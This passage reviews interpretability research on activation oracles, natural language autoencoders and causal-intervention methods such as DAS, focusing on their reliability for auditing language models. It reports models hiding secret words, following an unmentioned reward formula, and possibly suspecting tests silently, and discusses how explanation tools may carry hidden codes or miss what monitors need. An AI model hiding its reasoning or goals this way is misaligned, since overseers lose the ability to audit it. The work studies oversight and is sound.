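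Many answers were also hard to use. Of the oracle's answers about the model's reasoning on problems, 49.4% were too vague to be informative. One example was "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer was that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

The oracles did better at noticing small artificial changes. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the model's own text changed. Fine-tuning a model to have a secret may similarly add a consistent shift to its activations, in which case the good results on Taboo may not carry over to ordinary models. A later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future evaluations always include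 a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

### Blind spots

Training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations can make it worse at reading that model, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. On the models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word scored 71%, and those trained on a model hiding the same word scored 35%.

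The information was still inside the oracle. A linear probe on its later layers could identify the word well above chance, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in its answers. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon". The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question.

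This is a serious problem for auditing. An auditor could avoid it by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model that lacks the hidden trait, but such a version may not exist, or the auditor may not know which one it is. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read. The study covers only one base model.

### Newer recipes and confidence scores

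*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) responds to several of these criticisms. The team included Karvonen, who led the original work on oracles, and Nanda, who supervised the critique. The team thinks the old questions encouraged guessing because the activations often did not contain the answers. For the new dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

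They also took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained on text written by the model itself, and increased the strength of the inserted activations. On their new benchmark, where zero means chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.310 with the new questions alone and to 0.435 with all the changes. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers still call the gains in capability marginal, and say the main benefit is that the oracles are easier to use.

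They also argue that some of the poor results came from how researchers measured performance. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its AUC was 0.83, so the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" contained useful information. The choice of metric doesn't explain the earlier result, though, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC. The results more likely differ because of the models or the test examples.

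The number of activations also affects the oracle's performance. On a task about why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. The score with fifty was better than the result of asking the model itself with the full text.

Two other findings from Bauer and colleagues are less encouraging. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. They also once trained a version that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well, though they do not consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would have little advantage over a model that only reads the text, except for answering questions about what a particular activation contains or auditing a different model.

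Better confidence scores would make wrong answers less harmful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task, where four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal, and one oracle's ratings were higher on average when its answer was wrong. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best. It also improved accuracy, probably because it excluded generic words such as "secret".

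An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. For free-form answers, the most reliable measure was how often the oracle gave the same answer in 20 attempts. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter on Taboo, keeping only answers that came up in at least 8 of 10 attempts. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the cases. Agreement can't catch every mistake, because an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would be perfectly consistent.

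The questions in an oracle's training data also limit what it can report, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Bauer and colleagues expect the largest improvements to come from a better training task that needs no labels. They favour the natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe an activation in words that a second model can use to rebuild it.

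## Reconstruction through written descriptions

Like an ordinary SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to copy activations, but it passes the information through English text instead of a dictionary of directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) presented the method, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design. People don't have to write questions for an NLA, as they do for an activation oracle, or name its latents afterwards. However, the text can be false and still help to rebuild the activation.

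### The round trip

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and they insert the activation h, multiplied by a constant, in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, z. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, its only information about h, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into ĥ, a reconstruction of h.

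Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over activations from a large body of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the tool's squared error is 30% of the squared error from always returning h̄.

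The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward, because it chooses words by random sampling and the error can't be traced back through those choices. For open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and make the better-scoring ones more likely. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training favors the first, whether or not its claims are true.

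Neither model can start as a plain copy. The verbalizer would write nonsense at first, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study. Each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount.

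The warm start also keeps the text readable, which the reconstruction loss does not require. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled even as FVE rose. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start. The readable English therefore comes largely from Claude's summaries, and some of the content might too.

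Five tests with known answers suggest that reinforcement learning makes the descriptions more informative, though some gains are small. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%, so the NLA already had most of the ability after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

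An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. As with an SAE, the unexplained part could include something small that strongly affects the model's output.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and an NLA generates around 500 tokens for every activation it describes. But engineers may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

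### Finding a hypothesis without asking for it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that auditors often have only a vague idea why a model behaved oddly, which makes it hard to ask an oracle the right question. They also consider an unprompted description stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question. For example, asking an oracle whether the model thinks a user is Russian suggests an answer. The verbalizer's prompt is always the same, so it doesn't give such hints.

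Their best example comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written only in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other transcripts, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

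This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from weak clues. The researchers later found examples like this in the training data, which supports the hypothesis, but the evidence would be stronger if removing them had stopped the switching. Searching the training data for mismatched languages might have revealed the problem without an NLA.

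In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they contributed more to its answer than the tool's result did.

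Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit a model organism and to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

### Editing a description to change the output

Training never checks whether a description matches what the model does next, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this afterwards. They changed a few words in a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the two copies, Δ, to change the original activation:

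h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change.

In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

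The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one the reconstructor produced from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the failure on Opus.

In the second test, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random steering vector. The edit did not introduce the word "odd", so this result is harder to explain as steering promoting a word from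 the new description. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

The second test also doesn't show that the model held a belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had stated that even numbers were penalized. The test shows that changing the activation can change the model's choice, but not whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

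Steering can also introduce a concept that was absent from the original activation. A strong push towards "mouse" might have changed the rhyme even if the activation had contained nothing about rabbits. A useful control would be to edit claims known to be false and see whether steering works equally well.

### False claims and hidden codes

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim it made about them. About 64% of claims about the general theme were supported, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the topic. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language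 announcement of the method, gives another example, in which a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it.

The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and giving little weight to single details. This advice is based on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The study can't show how often the NLA is wrong about a model's plans or reasoning, which auditors most want to know about.

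The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader would not see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but it also removed information.

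These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording. They might miss a code in which a false statement reliably stands for something else, because a faithful paraphrase or translation would keep the false statement. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small artificial settings where the contents of every activation were known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor depended on them much less but still relied on the true ones, so the false statements had a meaning specific to the original pair. Large NLAs may not develop such codes, but paraphrasing alone can't rule them out.

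### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction to test explanations. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, the second part can be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

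They interpret the deletion results the same way. False claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the topic. True claims mattered most, but they are also usually the closest to the topic. If this difference had strongly favored true claims during training, the rate of false claims should have fallen.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment that supports the objection. Researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible descriptions. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, close to a normal NLA's 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's share of plausible claims to 7.6% from 21% after its warm start.

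Dingeto tested a released NLA for the same model by changing each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. This is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is known to be present. Still, the NLA reconstructed activations well while depending very little on most of its specific claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general topic seems to carry most of the information.

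Denamganaï's own experiment separates two tasks that reconstruction scores tend to conflate, identifying which activation a description belongs to and telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï scores a description by the cosine similarity between the reconstructor's output for it and the original activation. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The conversation's own description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

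The original description was then compared with versions in which another model had made a single claim false. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 72.8% includes the 50% expected by chance.

| Change to the description | Added error in the copy's direction | Original scores higher |
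|---|---|---|
| Use another conversation's description | 23.86° | 100% |
| Make one claim false | 0.06° | 60.2% |
| Swap one word without checking its meaning | 0.05° to 0.24° | 48% to 51% |
| Paraphrase lightly, keeping every claim | 1.78° | Not tested |

A true description in different words changed the reconstruction far more than a false description in nearly the same words. A private code probably doesn't explain the poor result. The median paraphrase by a model outside the pair moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as using another conversation's description did, and the false descriptions kept at least 96% of the NLA's own words.

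The test leaves out the claims that matter most for oversight, such as what the model plans or intends. Every false claim was about the conversation, so someone with the transcript could check it without an NLA. Denamganaï did not compare the test with checking the transcript, and made the false claims by editing descriptions instead of using ones the NLA had produced. The results come from a single released NLA, which could perform better or worse on claims about plans.

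The test could also make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, although NLAs often get details wrong. If the NLA had already invented the detail that the other model changed, the test would compare two false descriptions, and we would expect a result near chance. The 60.2% therefore mixes two failures, inventing details and failing to detect when they change.

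The score also depends on how the experiment reads the reconstructor's output. Denamganaï trained a small probe on that output to tell original descriptions from ones with cosmetic changes. The probe succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine. This suggests that the cosine may discard useful information, though nobody has yet tried the probe on the false rivals.

### Rewarding descriptions that rule out false ones

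The NLA loss compares each copy with one activation and never asks whether a description excludes a false alternative. Denamganaï proposes adding a term that does. Let s(c, z) measure how well a candidate statement c fits the NLA's description z. Let c₀ be a true statement and c₁, c₂ and so on be false ones. With a standard loss for this kind of task, the new objective would be

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · max(0, γ − s(c₀, z) + maxₖ s(cₖ, z))

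The weight λ sets how much the new term counts. The term is zero when the true statement scores at least γ higher than every false one. If γ is 0.2 and the highest-scoring false statement scores 0.6, a true statement scoring 0.7 leaves a penalty of 0.1. The verbalizer could reduce the penalty by writing "trademark" clearly enough to exclude "copyright".

The argument for this term is that training can't be expected to produce a distinction it never rewards. This explains why false details persist under the present objective, but the new one might not remove them, because the activation may not contain the correct detail. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. If an activation records only that the text concerns intellectual property, the NLA can't reliably determine from it whether the text is about trademark or copyright. It would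 be best for the NLA to leave the detail out, so the loss would also have to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

Some evidence suggests that training on comparisons helps. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a related tool that rebuilds the source text from an activation. They sampled eight versions of each text, scored them by how well another model could use them to answer questions and by whether they kept the right names and numbers, and trained the tool to prefer better versions over worse ones. When a small Qwen model read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score rose from 0.389 to 0.624. In a separate test, training only on the better versions hardly helped, so the gain seems to depend on the comparison.

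Part of this gain may reflect the judge's preferences, because the same model provided the rewards and the main test scores. Scores from a different judge also rose, from 0.64 to 0.77, for identifying the intent of harmful requests. But training on comparisons made some claims in medical summaries less accurate, because the rewards seldom covered facts such as the patient's name or sex. The tool invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, up from 6% before the comparisons, though still far below the 87–99% for tools trained to answer questions. Its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than a guess made without the text.

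Dingeto's attempts to train the verbalizer more directly were less successful. One experiment rewarded claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but the claims did not improve on an independent check, because the verbalizer had mostly rearranged its sentences. In another experiment, Dingeto first trained the small model Pythia-160M to keep certain words easy for a probe to read. The probe identified those words with about 80% precision, while the verbalizer reached only 44% to 63%. Neither a direct reward for true statements nor training on negative examples closed the gap. These experiments are close to what Denamganaï proposes, though a larger verbalizer might learn more.

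Changing the model under study helped. After this training, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported from Pythia's activations were correct, up from 6%. But engineers have to choose in advance which information to keep readable, and an auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method without altering the model.

The new term also needs statements that are known to be true or false. Researchers can get these for the input text but have none for a model's hidden intentions. A term trained only on statements about the input would therefore improve the claims that people can already check, but might not improve the others. It would also make the NLA less independent of labels, and that independence was the main argument for the method.

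Interventions could supply some of the missing labels. Denamganaï suggests steering a model towards different personas while keeping the transcript the same, so that only the activations reveal which persona is present. Researchers would have to confirm the effect separately, for example by reading the model's continuations, and check that steering had not produced activations unlike any the NLA was trained on. Šekrst and Geld propose a less demanding check on finished descriptions. An auditor would edit a claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts.

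## Whether a learned effect belongs to the network or to the tool

An intervention that changes a network's output as predicted shows that the change is possible, but not that the network produces it by the same mechanism on ordinary text. If training rewarded a tool for causing the change, the tool may have found a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. For example, an auditor might find a direction that turns a model's honest answers into lies. If the model doesn't use that direction when it lies without intervention, a monitor built on the direction may miss those lies.

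### Same output, different route

The plain end-to-end SAE is a mild case, because it preserved GPT-2's predictions but shifted activations in later layers away from their usual values. Braun and colleagues also found that the directions it learned had little in common with those of an ordinary SAE.

Training the SAE to match later layers reduced the drift to about the level of an ordinary SAE. It also made the learned directions much more like the ordinary SAE's, except for one group that stayed very different. These could be directions that matter to the predictions but that an ordinary SAE misses, or they could be left over from the original problem. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because an ordinary SAE doesn't give a true list of the network's features. Its reconstructions also disturb later layers, so matching its level of drift is a fairly weak standard.

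### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how a method like DAS can go wrong in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and returns twice the second plus the third, so its output is always x. They call the first hidden value causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero. The third transmits the input to the output.

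Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third value gives the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third value, also gives 5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output is right, but the value that normally carries the input hasn't changed. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the two runs, and the dormant value turns that difference into a change in the output. Swapping either one alone doesn't change the output. This direction and the genuine one both produce the required output, so the DAS loss doesn't separate them.

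Real networks have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation space can't affect anything downstream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop at "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that later heads use this to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in that MLP and then separately in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference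 is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means readable by the three heads that copy the name.

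In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't affect the output is removed, as the illusion predicts. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, the layer still had a direction with an even stronger effect, although it had learned nothing about names.

The residual-stream direction passes the same test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through it, while an MLP layer is easier to bypass.

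They extend the argument to a method for editing facts, which slightly changes an MLP's weights so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Such an edit is often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, and may work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that editing succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

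### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues apply the test from the table to the small network's third hidden value, which carries the signal. The output depends on the hidden values only through (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test appears to reject the genuine direction.

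However, this result depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is less than half as long. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, and the genuine direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case. The illusory direction then passes too, because its connected part also lies along (0, 2, 1). The small network illustrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show whether the test is sound.

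The reply's general point is stronger. Inputs change an activation in many ways, and there is no reason to expect all of them to line up with what later layers read, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the small network's coordinates swaps the roles of the genuine and illusory directions. They add that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

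Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so three components with such an effect would together reliably change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction only has to learn to return one answer.

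The two groups disagree less about what happens in these networks than about what to call it. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable if the question is what the network could do, but the first row of the table is strong evidence against it as an account of how GPT-2 normally picks the name. Copying everything the MLP computed makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the 46.7% can't be the layer's normal contribution.

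### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS is restricted to linear directions, which limits how much of a learned effect can come from the tool rather than the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, a perfect alignment exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the task it performs. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. They also assume that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers and that the network solves the task.

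The middle assumptions matter most. If each input produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and store the result in the coordinates that researchers will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can output whichever activation leads to the required result. The map has then done the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

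The experiments show that such maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps to align an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to Pythia models with random weights. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on pairs held out from training. They also got high scores from trained models too small to do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia only starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every step. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

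A finding from the original DAS work also disappeared with non-linear maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much better in the early layers than in the third, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparison. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that training will find one or that it will work on new inputs. The score for one hypothesis, that the network stores the first object's identity, stayed near 50% even with the non-linear maps used, probably because they were too small. But the result still creates what Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, and a high score from a flexible map may be weak evidence about the network. They know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

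### Activations the network never computes

Even a straight swap can produce an activation that the network never computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre. The same happens with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured real interventions and found that average-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS produced unusual activations.

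Some of these departures are harmless, for instance when later layers ignore them. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one example, the network's activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

and is zero for all four. To turn B into A, the researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value rises to 0.5. This alone makes the network answer A, so the intervention succeeds through a unit that no natural A input ever activates.

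As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The unit becomes inactive and the network no longer outputs A. This confirms that the unit caused the change, but it also shows a weakness of the remedy. The network doesn't naturally produce this mixture either, and doesn't classify it as A, although it is made from two A activations.

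A hidden pathway can also change how the network responds to another signal. In an extended version of the example, a context signal can't normally produce a third answer, C, at any strength below 1. After the intervention, it produces C at strengths above 0.75. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would think the intervention had merely changed the answer from B to A.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss:

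½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched activation and h* is the average of natural activations that have the values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term made the patched activations more natural without reducing IIA. In an artificial task, training on only a version of this term cut the distance between natural and patched activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Bringing patched activations closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

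### Comparing a part with the whole

None of these results shows how much of a particular learned effect the network would produce by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose whole-state patching as a reference that requires no training. Researchers copy the entire activation at one location in the network from the source run into the base run, which transfers everything the network computed there. Benchmarks such as CausalGym already report the result as a baseline, and Tanyel and Ayvaz use it to measure how much of a learned effect is excess.

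Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, taken halfway between them. A small change v to the activation changes the output by about w·v. If a tool splits Δ into a part p along its learned direction and a remainder r at right angles to it, then

w·p + w·r = w·Δ

To first order, ignoring curvature, the effects of the two parts sum to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part moves the output in the opposite direction.

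The running example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and a review that calls a movie "sweet" and says the writer "cherished it". The source review is negative, and the output measure is the log odds of "terrible" over "great". T is the change in this measure when the whole input is replaced. The prediction depends only on the last layer's activation at the last token, so patching the whole state there also changes the measure by exactly T. Patching a direction learned by DAS changes it by 3.0 T. By the theorem, patching the remainder must change it by about (1 − 3.0) T = −2.0 T.

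This could mean that the model has a strong mechanism for negative reviews and a second one that opposes it, but geometry alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose changing the input moves an activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does swapping only the first coordinate. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and changes the output by about 1.21. The remainder, (0.15, −0.35), changes the output by about −0.21. Changing the input never moves the second coordinate, so the apparent opposition comes entirely from the chosen direction.

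When all pairs share one direction that the output depends on, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. At 45° this gives the 1.21 of the example. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole.

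The training objective determines where in this range a tool ends up. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish three kinds.

| Objective | Example | What it rewards | Effect at the last activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-seeking | DAS with cross-entropy | A larger effect, without a natural stopping point | Medians of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
| Target-aimed | DAS with squared error to T | An effect of a set size | A median of 3.0% from T |
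| Representation-only | Difference of class averages, linear probe | Something other than the intervention's effect | T for the difference of averages, to first order, when all pairs change the activation along one line |

The first two rows come from fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks drawn from a pool of 90. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Both versions started from the same random directions and differed only in the loss, which is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective. The excess also tends to grow with model size.

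A second feature might still oppose the one under study. In CausalGym's grammar tasks, for example, the source often changes the noun as well as its number. When only the number changed, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this excess either, because the learned shift can carry over to them.

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one token usually gives less than T, because other tokens also carry information. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with DAS at 18,221 places in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen, whole-state patching moved the output by 0.09 T and DAS moved it by 0.86 T. When they held the model's attention fixed, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared. The learned direction had worked mostly by making later layers attend more to that word.

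At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no clear effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but a map of them would suggest that the network uses places it doesn't use. Even the squared-error version overshot inside the network when its target was T, and it came close to the whole-state effect only when trained to match it. That match comes partly from the training target, so it doesn't show that the direction is right.

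### CausalGym reconsidered

On CausalGym, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mixes up the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. In their corrected runs on those tasks, the scores of probes and class averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching, so the published gap between DAS and probes was probably too large. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at every model size they reran.

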